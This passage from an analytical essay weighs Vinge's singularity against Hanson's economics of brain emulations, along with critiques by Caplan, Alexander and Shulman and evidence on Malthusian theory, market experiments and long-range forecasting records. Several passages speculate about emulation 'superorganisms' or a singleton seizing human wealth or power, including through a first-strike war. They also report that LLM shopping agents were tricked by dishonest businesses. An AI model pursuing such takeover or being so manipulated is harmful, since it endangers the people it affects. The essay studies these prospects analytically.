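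The goldfish comparison therefore doesn't apply to the people in Hanson's emulation society, as long as nobody redesigns them. Vinge and Hanson could both have been right about the minds each was describing.

### Singularity or horizon

Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued that nobody would ever reach the singularity. He thought of it as the limit of what a person can imagine about the future. As people become more intelligent, they can imagine more, so the limit moves ahead of them. He thought the list's members had already passed the limit an isolated tribesman would see, and they still considered themselves ordinary humans.

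On 19 September, Vinge agreed that "horizon" was the better word for someone who became superhuman along the way. He kept "singularity" because he thought the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, while "horizon" suggested a technical advance of the kind people had always adapted to. "Horizon" also implies that the same person is there before and after the change. Vinge doubted this, and his comparison with an embryo made that point. If the processes in a distributed system reached human power and kept merging and dividing, he found it hard to describe this as "us" moving on to better things.

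Lorrey's account also depends on everyone being able to keep up, since the horizon would stop moving for anyone who couldn't. But he expected some groups to fall so far behind that they could no longer understand the rest, and thought there would be "niches and reservations" for them.

### From whether to when

In a post on 7 September, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though Vinge "for some reason" still liked the word. Hanson now found it hard to object to the milder phrase "qualitatively less understandable", and he granted that more advanced technologies might allow styles of thought radically different from ours.

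Hanson now thought the central issue was timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might build superhuman minds at some point in the next billion years, and that we might find it very difficult to imagine what followed. Vinge expected such minds within decades and thought the world would be transformed only a few years later. Hanson called that a radical claim that few people endorsed, and asked for an analysis to support it.

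Vinge argued from evolution, in which each faster way of simulating the world had sped up adaptation. Hanson read this as a claim that progress speeds up with the processors involved. He objected that progress had become much faster over the last hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster. He added that much faster computers had not increased the rate of progress much over the last century. Finney replied that computers might not yet have reached the scale at which they made a difference, and thought they could provide most of the world's thinking power within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the economy might double only every two years, which might be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

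Yudkowsky had published a more dramatic calculation. Suppose that researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that the computers then take over the research. The next doubling takes them two years of their own time, which is now one year of ours, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

after which the speed is infinite. Each doubling of speed halves the time to the next, so this behaves like Sandberg's growth equation with φ equal to 2. Hanson asked whether doubling the number of people in chip research next year would halve the time needed to improve chips, and thought few people would expect that. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation as an illustration of feedback and not as a technical argument. Sullivan pointed out that engineers had long used each generation of chips to design the next, and the result had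 been exponential growth. He saw no reason for the next step to be explosive.

Hanson had wanted Vinge to defend his claims or, failing that, the list to agree that Vinge had not supported them with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky (1998) objected in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that Vinge was busy and that an analysis by one of Vinge's supporters ought to count too. After Vinge's post of 16 September, Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle", complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. This was a little unfair, since Vinge had also said that the changes would be harder to understand than earlier ones, a point Hanson had granted nine days before.

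### Understanding that arrives too late

Understanding may also come too late to help a forecaster. *Re: The Singularity*, an earlier message to the list, argued that people could understand a superintelligence in principle and eventually in detail, but that the detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time they had it. The message compared this to an 8086 chip trying to break codes that a much faster chip changes every day. If each code takes a month to break, the faster chip will have changed the code about thirty times before the 8086 breaks the first one, and the 8086 will fall further behind with every code.

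A mind that runs a million times faster than ours lives through about 2,740 years in one of our days. Its customs and plans might last as long by its own clock as ours do by ours, and still be gone before we had described them. The table gives illustrative cases, including a mind running a thousand times faster than a human, the speed Hanson expects to be typical of emulations.

| Pattern | Subjective lifetime | Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed | Calendar time at 1,000,000 times |
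|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | 1 year | 9 hours | 32 seconds |
| Business plan | 10 years | 3.7 days | 5 minutes |
| Constitution | 200 years | 73 days | 1.8 hours |

Suppose a human anthropologist needs six months to study a society and write up the results. If the society runs at a thousand times human speed, only patterns that last more than 500 subjective years will still exist when she finishes. At a million times, they have to last half a million years. This difficulty comes from speed, not intelligence, so it also applies to weak superhumanity, including emulations whose minds are otherwise just like ours.

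Adding researchers would help only partly. Max More, a philosopher who contributed to the exchange, noted that a community can match one fast thinker by dividing the work among its members. A million people do as much thinking in a day as one mind running a million times faster. But if each step of an argument depends on the one before, the fast mind can complete thousands of years' worth of steps before the million people finish their first day.

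More also argued that superfast minds would often have to wait, because they would need to run experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, which would feel like roughly 77,000 years to a mind a million times faster than ours. Such a mind would surely look for a quicker material, so forecasts can't safely rely on today's building times. But whatever it built would still take some time to move and assemble, and a human observer could follow changes in buildings and power supplies much more easily than changes in opinion.

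A forecaster can also avoid the race by starting early. Hanson worked out his emulation society before any emulation existed, so he could take as long as he liked. Such a forecast has to rest on things that will stay the same, or change predictably, while the fast minds are running. His wage forecast depends on the cost of hardware and on whether enough capable people will agree to be copied, and it would hold through any number of changes in fashion. His forecasts about manners and religion are more likely to be wrong, because a typical emulation would live through a thousand years for each year of ours, and manners and religion could change many times in that period.

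## Would emulations stay human enough for social science?

Vinge accepted that plain uploads are only weakly superhuman, however fast they run, and Hanson stopped forecasting where engineers learn to redesign minds. They mostly described different worlds, though Vinge's may grow out of Hanson's. The value of Hanson's economics depends on how soon engineers learn to redesign minds. His forecast covers a long history if a thousand subjective years pass before anyone can alter a mind much, but only a brief opening phase if ten do. For minds running a thousand times faster than ours, ten subjective years would last less than four calendar days.

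Some writers expect little delay between uploading a mind and enhancing it. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes scanning a brain, loading the result into a computer and enhancing it as steps in a single process. But he gives no timetable for enhancement, and the dispute over *The Age of Em* is largely about how soon it would happen.

### Choosing whom to copy

Emulations could be unlike most people even if nobody edited them. Hanson often reasons that because emulations are copies of humans, they will do what humans usually do in the same situation. Caplan pointed out in his 2016 Econlib review that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. He expected them to pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and concluded that most of the detail in Hanson's book is roughly the opposite of what would happen.

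Hanson answered a similar criticism in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that breaks make people more productive however motivated they are, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that workers who attend only to the task in front of them often lose out to colleagues who are better at office politics. This is a fair description of long careers, but a copy that exists for one hour to do one task has no colleagues to win over. Hanson told a commenter on Caplan's review that in many jobs workers gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. Emulations in those jobs would probably resemble today's successful professionals more than Caplan's robots.

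The wage forecast still holds under this kind of selection, but forecasts about love, leisure and manners may not. The people chosen would still be human, though, and psychologists could study such people today.

The emulations' temperament matters more for what happens to humans. Caplan doubted Hanson's hope that emulations would treat humans like retirees, because emulations would live through millennia in one human year. He wrote that even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over a human year would be about 40 per cent. That figure implies about a hundred generations a year. If generations lasted 25 years and emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, there would be 40 generations a year and the chance would be 18 per cent. Yet Caplan also thought that emulations chosen for their docility would pose no serious threat, so his forecast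 depends on the character he assumes they have.

### Editing the emulated brain

*The Age of Em* assumes that engineers can make only "a limited set of tweaks" to the emulated brain, which remains poorly understood. According to Peter McCluskey's review (Bayesian Investor, *Book review*, 2016), Hanson allows for enhancements that at most double IQ, after which further tweaks bring little. McCluskey listed the idea that emulated brains will stay hard to understand among the assumptions he found most uncertain.

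In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, an exchange on the Extropians' email list, Hanson (2016) compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as object code, the version a machine runs, without the source code its programmers wrote. He argued that even someone with dozens of such programs would find it very hard to extract a clean, general one from them. Rafal Smigrodzki, another list member, objected that brains organise themselves from a few principles and divide into modules. He noted that a few hundred electrodes and some software can already bypass large parts of the nervous system and move a limb. Hanson replied that this single result did not show that brains are more modular than most software, and that the hope of editing them easily sounded like wishful thinking.

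In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander expected emulations to end up "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". This would not require anyone to read their code. He pointed out that drugs already change what people want. A high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil suppresses sexual desire, and stimulants keep people focused on a task. An engineer could give an emulation the effect of a stimulant in one small region of the brain, with no body to harm and a saved copy to restore if something went wrong. Researchers could run randomised trials on thousands of copies of the same person. Alexander also worried that employers would control their workers' reward centres, which he considered worse than slavery.

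Hanson treated much of this as a disagreement about values. He wrote that Alexander had accepted nearly everything within the book's main focus, but valued leisure too highly to see devoted workers as human. But Alexander's claim that emulations would no longer fall in love is a prediction about behaviour, and if he is right, the book's forecasts about love and friendship are wrong. Hanson's better reply was that our habits and brain modules exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so engineers would do better to repair and repurpose them than to throw them out. He offered no long-term assurances, and claimed only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive early in the era.

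Ignorance of how the brain works would limit changes to emulations less than Hanson supposes. People bred wolves into dogs without knowing anything about genes. Trial and error needs plenty of subjects and a way to measure success, and an emulation society would have both. Suppose one random change in a thousand raises productivity by 1 per cent and the rest do nothing or cause harm. A laboratory that tested a thousand changes each subjective month would double productivity in about 70 subjective months if the gains kept compounding. At a thousand times human speed, that is about two days. Hanson's forecast therefore holds only if the gains run out early, as he believes they would. Nobody has tested this on any brain, and the example of dogs suggests that breeders can change temperament a great deal without creating a new kind of mind.

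Competition would spread small improvements quickly. A commenter on Hanson's reply argued that if someone edited one emulation to do the same work with 10 per cent less computing, her copies could take over an industry. If running an emulation costs $500 a year, the edited one would cost $450 and wages would fall towards that figure, so wages would still depend on running costs. But theories that treat pay as an incentive would fail for workers whose employers control what they enjoy, because those workers would not need bonuses.

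Alexander imagined the process ending in an "Ascended Economy", in which companies without human workers, owners or customers trade with one another for ever. Another of Caplan's readers had asked what an economy of emulations could produce that would double every month. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means things such as computers, energy and cooling. An economist could measure that growth in hardware and power, but rising output would no longer indicate that anyone was better off.

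### Merging and dividing minds

If emulations could merge, economists would find it hard to count workers. Suppose three emulations that each cost $500 a year combine into one mind that uses all their hardware. The population is now either one or still three, depending on the definition, and so the wage per head depends on the definition too. The hardware still costs $1,500 a year, which whatever runs on it has to earn or get from another source. A forecast of the price of computation would still hold, and the speed of light would still limit how quickly minds could converse.

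Hanson's assumption that brains are opaque gives him a stronger argument against merging minds than against editing them. In his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that keeps all their adaptations. Trial and error is also less useful for merging than for editing, because memories formed in two separate lives have no shared organization.

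Emulations might also become less human by outsourcing their thinking. In his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagined uploads buying more and more of their thinking from specialised modules, until what remained was efficient but perhaps not conscious. He feared that unrestrained competition could remove happiness and humour as well. Competition would still push the modules' prices towards their running costs, but an observer could no longer infer what the economy's members wanted from what people want.

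### Copies that act as one body

Even if every emulation kept a human mind, a group of them could behave unlike anything in human society. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He argues that competition would favour such groups.

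Their simplest advantage is that they can save a worker's state when she is at her best, start a copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy when the job is done. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold. For example, an ordinary emulation who works 10 hours in every 24, at two-thirds of her best pace on average, does the equivalent of 6.7 hours at her best. A succession of fresh copies on the same hardware does 24 hours' worth, or 3.6 times as much. If the hardware costs $500 a year, competition between such groups would push the price of an ordinary emulation's yearly output down to about $139, so an emulation who refused to be deleted could not pay for her own hardware.

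Some people might well accept these terms. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He notes that the survey asked about a person's own continuation, while the relevant case for a superorganism is copies who share an ancestor. But he suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might also accept deletion if other copies could take up her projects.

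The group could improve its members by teaching thousands of copies in different ways, keeping the best and deleting the rest. It could test a saved copy's loyalty exhaustively and replace each working copy before experience changed its values. Shulman also thought the group could profit from its improvements without patents or copyright, because its members would not multiply without limit and drive down their own wages. Wages could then stay above running costs, as they could if a single clan controlled a profession.

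Hanson agreed that shared values help people to coordinate but thought Shulman underestimated their drawbacks. Species and companies achieve much more loyalty on small scales than on large ones. A group that keeps restarting from one saved mind also loses what its copies learned in different jobs. Hanson thought property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains with fewer drawbacks. For example, before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live.

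This is a convincing reply to the idea that superorganisms would keep growing until one covered the world. It is weaker against small superorganisms, since a 3.6-fold advantage requires only copies who accept deletion after a day's work, and Hanson expects many short-lived copies. Economics could still describe competition between such groups by treating each one as a firm. The theory might even fit them better than it fits today's firms, whose managers and workers often want different things. But there would be no pay bargaining or strikes within a group for economists to explain.

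### When one body makes the decisions

Shulman thought superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form, and gave the example of a war in which either of two powers could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90 per cent of its population in the retaliation. Members who care about their own survival would face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism would regard the loss as temporary. If its economy doubled every month, the figure in Hanson's book, it could replace those members in a little over three months.

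A singleton might also form by treaty. Shulman imagined rival superorganisms contributing copies to joint inspection teams, which would check everyone for violations. The inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state and so forget any secrets they had learned. Emulations might want such a treaty to escape a competition in which any group that refused a risky but productive edit would starve.

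The derivation of wages fails completely if a singleton owns all the hardware and decides how many copies to run. With no rival to undercut it, the singleton can set both the population and what its workers receive. A forecaster would have to know its goals, as with Bostrom's tracks. But a singleton need not abolish markets. Shulman allowed that one might enforce a liberal democratic constitution, and its citizens could then trade much as people do now. Even a singleton that planned everything would face running costs and communication delays, so an engineer could still partly predict where it would put its computers.

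### Would emulations come first?

Hanson's scenario also requires emulations to replace most human labour before other machines do. He told Horgan that the computers, scans and cell models would probably be good enough within roughly a century. In his book he assumes that AI built from scratch will be less than halfway to human abilities by then. His main evidence was AI researchers' informal estimate of 5 to 10 per cent progress in twenty years.

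Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years. For brain emulation, Hanson had relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, had not asked any neuroscientists. Hanson's extrapolation also assumes that research never speeds up. If each twenty-year period achieved twice as much as the one before, the same progress of 5 to 10 per cent in the first twenty years would leave about 50 to 65 more years, not 180 to 380. Hanson had argued that extra funding usually brings much less than proportionate progress, but Alexander found that the study Hanson cited concerned crop yields and government spending on agricultural research.

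Alexander added that engineers have usually built machines before understanding the biology that does the same job, as the Wright brothers did with flight. In his reply, Hanson did not contest these points in detail and said he claimed less expertise on whether emulations would come first.

Brain emulation had achieved little by 2016. Biologists had known for thirty years how the 302 neurons of a small worm connect, but OpenWorm, the leading project to simulate it, was still "reluctant to make bold claims" about how closely its model behaved like the animal. Mapping has since become much faster. In 2024 researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, and in 2025 another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Simulations based on the fly's wiring correctly predict some of its responses to taste,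 but they use greatly simplified neurons and do not reproduce a whole fly's behaviour. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and Hanson's recipe also needs an accurate model of every type of cell.

Over the same years, engineers trained language models on human writing until they could hold conversations and write software, without copying anyone's brain. The website for *The Age of Em*, which lists the 2018 revised paperback, gives "perhaps a century" for the arrival of cheap emulations. At the present pace, AI built from scratch will almost certainly arrive sooner. AI might bring emulations sooner too by greatly speeding up neuroscience, but they would then arrive in an economy that AI had already transformed.

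### What remains if the condition fails

Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his assumptions held, and at least 10 per cent overall. If the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, the two figures would imply a one-in-three chance of the assumptions holding, which now looks too high.

A conditional forecast can still be valuable if its condition fails, because many of its steps may depend on only part of that condition. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg argued that the economic arguments seem fairly robust whether the workers are emulations or AI, since in both cases investors can turn capital almost directly into labour. Shulman also applied his argument to copyable programs in general in his Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.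 The table sorts Hanson's forecasts by what they require of the minds involved.

| Forecast | What the minds must be like | Does it hold for AI built from scratch? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs little more than the hardware | Cheap to copy, with competing suppliers | Yes, if no owner can restrict copying |
| The economy grows much faster | Able to do nearly all human work | Yes |
| Fast minds stay close together | In need of quick replies from one another | Yes, for work that needs such replies |
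| A few lineages do most of the work | Copyable, and unequal in skill | Probably |
| Workers retire after a few subjective centuries | Inclined to grow inflexible, as Hanson supposes human minds do | No |
| Clan members trust one another | Loyal to their own copies | Only if someone designs or trains them to be |
| Workers make friends and fall in love | Human in their motives | No |

Even the first row changes in one important way, because an emulation who earned wages would spend them on her own hardware, while payment for an AI's work goes to its owner. If one company owned the best system and could stop others from copying it, it could charge well above the running cost, as a clan with a monopoly could. The forecaster would then also need to know how long a rival would take to build an equally good system.

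## How social theory and long-range forecasts have fared through large changes

Hanson's forecasts and Vinge's claim cannot be checked directly, because no emulation society or superhuman society exists. The nearest evidence comes from theories that economists have applied to very different societies, and from old forecasts whose dates have passed.

### Malthus before and after 1800

Malthus, whose name economists give to the low wages Hanson forecasts, published his theory in 1798. He argued that when incomes rise, parents raise more children who survive. The extra workers have to share the same land, so each produces less, and incomes fall back to where they began. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, turned this into a small model. Income per worker is

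y = (AX/L)^α

where A is the level of technology, X is land, L is the number of workers, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters. Each adult spends a fraction γ of her income on children, and each child costs ρ to raise, so she raises γy/ρ of them. Every child in the model has a single parent, so the population holds steady when each adult raises exactly one. That happens when

y = ρ/γ

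This result does not depend on land or technology. Suppose that ρ/γ is 1, α is 0.5 and technology suddenly doubles. Income jumps to 1.41, then falls to 1.19, 1.09 and 1.04 over the next three generations. Eventually income returns to 1, and the population is twice as large. Hanson's wage result has much the same form, with the cost of running an emulation in place of the cost of raising a child.

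Ashraf and Galor tested the theory by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. A large population may itself produce more inventions, so simply comparing advanced countries with less advanced ones would have been a poor test. They therefore used the date at which each region took up farming as a stand-in for its later technology, since regions that started earlier had a long lead in developing it. They also used the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication in each region in prehistoric times, which later populations could not have influenced. Better land and better technology went with much denser populations in all three years, but had no statistically significant effect on income per person.

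The study has weaker evidence on income than on population density. There are too few income estimates from those centuries to run the test based on wild species, and with so little data a real effect might not be statistically significant. But the estimated effects on income were only about a tenth as large as those on population density. Countries whose technology had advanced most between 1000 BC and AD 1 also became more crowded over the next thousand years without becoming noticeably richer.

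This supports Hanson's view. As far as anyone can tell, the theory held across societies with different religions, governments and family customs. An economist who knew none of these details could have forecast that a better plough would eventually increase the number of farmers but not their incomes.

The theory stopped working in the past two centuries, when income per person rose about tenfold. Faster technological progress alone cannot explain this rise within the model. If technology improves by the same factor in every generation, income settles at that factor times ρ/γ. For income to stay at ten times its old level, the population would have to grow tenfold in each generation, which means twenty surviving children for every couple. Instead, couples in the richer countries began to have fewer children. *Unified Growth Theory* (Galor, 2005) describes how economists had to develop a new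 theory to cover both the long stagnation and modern growth, because their existing models did not fit most of human history.

Someone who shares Vinge's doubts can point out that a pattern thousands of years old broke down within a few generations of Malthus's book, although human minds had hardly changed. Hanson can reply that the theory failed because one of its conditions failed, and that cheap copying would restore that condition. A population of emulations could grow as fast as factories make hardware for it, without being limited by how many children parents can raise. This is a good reply, but Malthus could not have known that his condition was about to fail, and a sound conditional forecast can still mislead anyone who assumes that present conditions will last.

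### When the rules change

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason why patterns in past data can stop holding. Economists were then advising governments with large statistical models fitted to past behaviour. Lucas objected that the equations described what people chose to do under the old policies. If a government changes its policy, people have reason to choose differently, and the equations change too.

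His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is easiest to see with inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of inflation above that, because firms hire more workers when the wages they agreed in advance turn out to be cheap. If people expect 2 per cent inflation and get 4 per cent, unemployment falls to 4 per cent. A statistician looking at past years would conclude that a government can lower unemployment by raising inflation. But if the government aims for 4 per cent inflation every year, workers come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent. Inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, which many economists took as support for Lucas, though some thought it had other causes.

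The usual remedy is to derive a forecast from people's incentives instead of extending a measured pattern. Hanson's growth eras are a measured pattern, and the fitted curve doesn't explain why the next speed-up should resemble the earlier ones. His wage forecast is better supported, because the profit motive behind it would persist under any laws that still allowed copying and competition.

Lucas, however, was thinking about new policies for the same people. His remedy works if their wants and abilities stay roughly the same while the rules change. Editing an emulation's brain could change what she wants, and a forecast based on her old incentives might then fail along with the measured patterns. The safest forecasts would depend very little on what individuals want or how they think.

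### Traders without intelligence

There is some experimental evidence that such results exist. Economists often run double auctions with human volunteers. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the volunteers with programs that made random bids and offers. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both call out prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. The experimenter tells each buyer what a unit is worth to her and each seller what it costs him. The auction's efficiency is the total gain from all its trades as a share of the largest gain possible.

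Gode and Sunder's trading programs had no memory, made no plans and did not try to profit. The only rule was a budget constraint, so no program could buy above its value or sell below its cost. With this rule, efficiency came close to 100 per cent, about as high as human traders achieve in similar auctions. Gode and Sunder concluded that most of the efficiency came from the structure of the auction rather than from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

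A market with two buyers and two sellers shows why the constraint, which rules out any trade that loses money, has such a large effect. The buyers value a unit at $10 and $6, and the sellers' costs are $2 and $8. The best outcome is a single trade between the $10 buyer and the $2 seller, which gains $8. Random bidding could instead match the $10 buyer with the $8 seller and the $6 buyer with the $2 seller, for a total gain of $6. This is the worst possible outcome if trading continues until no permitted trade is left, and it still captures 75 per cent of the $8. Buyers with high values also bid more on average, so they tend to trade first, which moves the result closer to the best one.

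Later work has narrowed the finding. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the experiment and found that its results depend heavily on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules. Other economists objected that the budget constraint is not really part of the market, since auctions don't stop buyers from paying too much. They also found that prices in these simulations do not properly converge. The experiment is therefore better evidence that simple traders can find most of the available gains than it is for price forecasts such as Hanson's wage forecast.

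Hanson's forecast has something that works like the budget constraint, since a copy who cannot pay for her hardware stops running whether or not she understands why. But high wages don't fall as automatically, because somebody has to notice the profit first.

Traders' minds matter more when trading involves more than naming a price. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft built a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace, where some language-model agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented competing businesses. The agents had to search for suitable businesses, exchange messages and compare offers. The strongest models came close to the best possible results, but only when the search tool found the right businesses for them. Models differed in how far they fell short and how easily a dishonest business could trick them. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received,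 so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering a better product.

An economist could still have predicted that businesses in this market would compete for customers. To predict that they would do better competing on speed than on quality, she would have needed to know about a quirk of these particular models. Owners could probably train that quirk away, and customers would have good reason to want them to. But other models might have quirks that nobody had measured, and a forecast of how the market divides its gains would then be wrong in ways that nobody could discover from the theory behind it.

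### How long-range forecasts have turned out

A forecaster may get the future wrong even if the theory holds, so the record of actual predictions matters too. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned professional futurist, and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to a prediction so bad that they wondered what its makers had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two grades.

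About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The experts gave some of their best ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Some of the worst ratings went to human hibernation lasting months and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The hit rate for computing and communications was about 80 per cent, and no other field exceeded about 50 per cent. Albright attributes the higher rate to the falling cost and rising power of computing components, which were already clear trends in 1967 and continued.

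Kahn and Wiener expected too much change outside electronics. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, observes that anyone who extrapolated the earlier pace of progress in materials, transport and medicine would have made the same mistake. He adds that automated grocery shops were technically feasible by the 1990s, but people did not want them. Even with ordinary human customers, knowing what engineers can build does not tell a forecaster what people will choose.

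Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks they most likely meant that they expected about that many to come true. If so, they were badly overconfident. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. Giving every forecast on the list a 90 per cent chance would have scored 0.45 on average, or about 0.17 on the computing forecasts alone.

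Muehlhauser also points out that nobody asked other informed people in 1967 to judge the same hundred items, so it is hard to tell whether 45 per cent was a good result. He looked for better evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) but found little. Most old forecasts came without probabilities, and many were too vague to grade. For example, a 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 did not define "reliable". The organisers of even the best-known forecasting exercises seem never to have checked how their forecasts turned out.

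Hanson's forecast that wages will stay within about a factor of four of hardware costs is precise enough to grade, but only if emulations arrive. Vinge forecast that superhuman minds would appear between 2005 and 2030. That period will soon end, but judges would have to agree on what counts as greater than human before they could grade the forecast.

Some large totals have been easier to forecast than others. A 1980 forecast cited by Muehlhauser put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980, which limited how wrong the forecast could be. Energy forecasts did worse. Many of the major studies of the previous fifty years overestimated how much energy the United States would use in 2000 because they made too little allowance for surprises, according to Berkeley Lab's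 *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002). Demand for energy had no comparable constraint. A population of emulations would be more like energy demand in this respect, because owners could create or delete a billion of them in a short time.

The most careful long-range test began with questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock put to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also judged whether various borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) graded the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. The table compares the participants' average Brier scores with the score from always predicting no change.

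| Forecast | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Accuracy declined over longer forecasting periods but did not disappear. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the declarations that happened and 9 per cent to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52 and 13 per cent. Specialist knowledge made no difference to forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the requirements for building a bomb follow from well-understood science, whereas political scientists have no comparably firm knowledge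 of why borders change.

One specialist's 1997 forecast about nuclear weapons resembles the forecasts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky make from goals and limits. The specialist noted that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces deterred most of them, and named South Asia and North Korea as places where national feeling would outweigh sanctions. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The specialist needed to know what each government wanted and what might stop it, but not how its leaders made decisions.

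These results show that some 25-year forecasts can beat simple rules, but the evidence is very limited. The successful nuclear forecasts concern just three countries. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the participants spent about a minute on each country. The period was also fairly calm. The nuclear specialists thought a nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did, so they scored better when none came. Had one broken out between 1997 and 2007, their average score on that question would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the rest, where higher is worse. Forecasters who do well in ordinary times can therefore do worst in a catastrophe, so their record may not carry over to a change as large as the arrival of superhuman minds.

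Recent forecasts of AI progress have erred in the opposite direction from most of Kahn and Wiener's, by expecting too little. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, discussed threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more worried about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. The tournament included questions about what AI systems would soon be able to do, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, graded some of the answers in 2025. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across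 this question and three standard tests of language models, the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent.

Four questions about one technology are a small sample, and the questions are related, so a forecaster who misjudged one would probably misjudge the others. They are still some evidence against assuming that a good general forecasting record carries over to AI. They also concern what machines can do, not how a society of them would be organised, and a forecaster could be wrong by years about when such a society will appear and still be right about its wages.

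### Beyond the record

None of these cases includes minds better in kind than ours. The societies Ashraf and Galor compared were all human, Gode and Sunder's traders were far simpler than people, and language models learned mostly from human writing. The evidence is therefore much more relevant to emulations, whose minds would start out human, than to the strongly superhuman minds Vinge described.

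The random traders may come closest to a test of Vinge's claim. A result that holds both for people and for programs with no intelligence is more likely to hold for superhuman minds than one that economists have seen only among people. But Gode and Sunder's programs could not rewrite the rules of the auction, form a cartel or take goods without paying. People sometimes do all three in real markets, and a much more capable mind might do them easily.

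## What each view let analysts say about digital minds

Until a society of digital minds exists, nobody can find out which of the three views forecasts it best. But people have been writing about such societies for more than thirty years, so we can compare what each view led its holders to discuss and leave out. The table shows how far analysts can answer five questions using each view. "Horizon view" means Vinge's claim in its strong form, and the economic view assumes Hanson's conditions, with minds that are cheap to copy and suppliers that compete.

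| Question | Horizon view | Economic view | Goals and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Silence. Even the number of selves might keep changing | Range. As many as can pay for their hardware, which depends on demand for labour | Range. Physics sets a ceiling, and the winning goal decides between a few huge minds and trillions of small ones |
| Wages | Silence | Answer. A little above the cost of running a mind | Silence if one agent runs everything |
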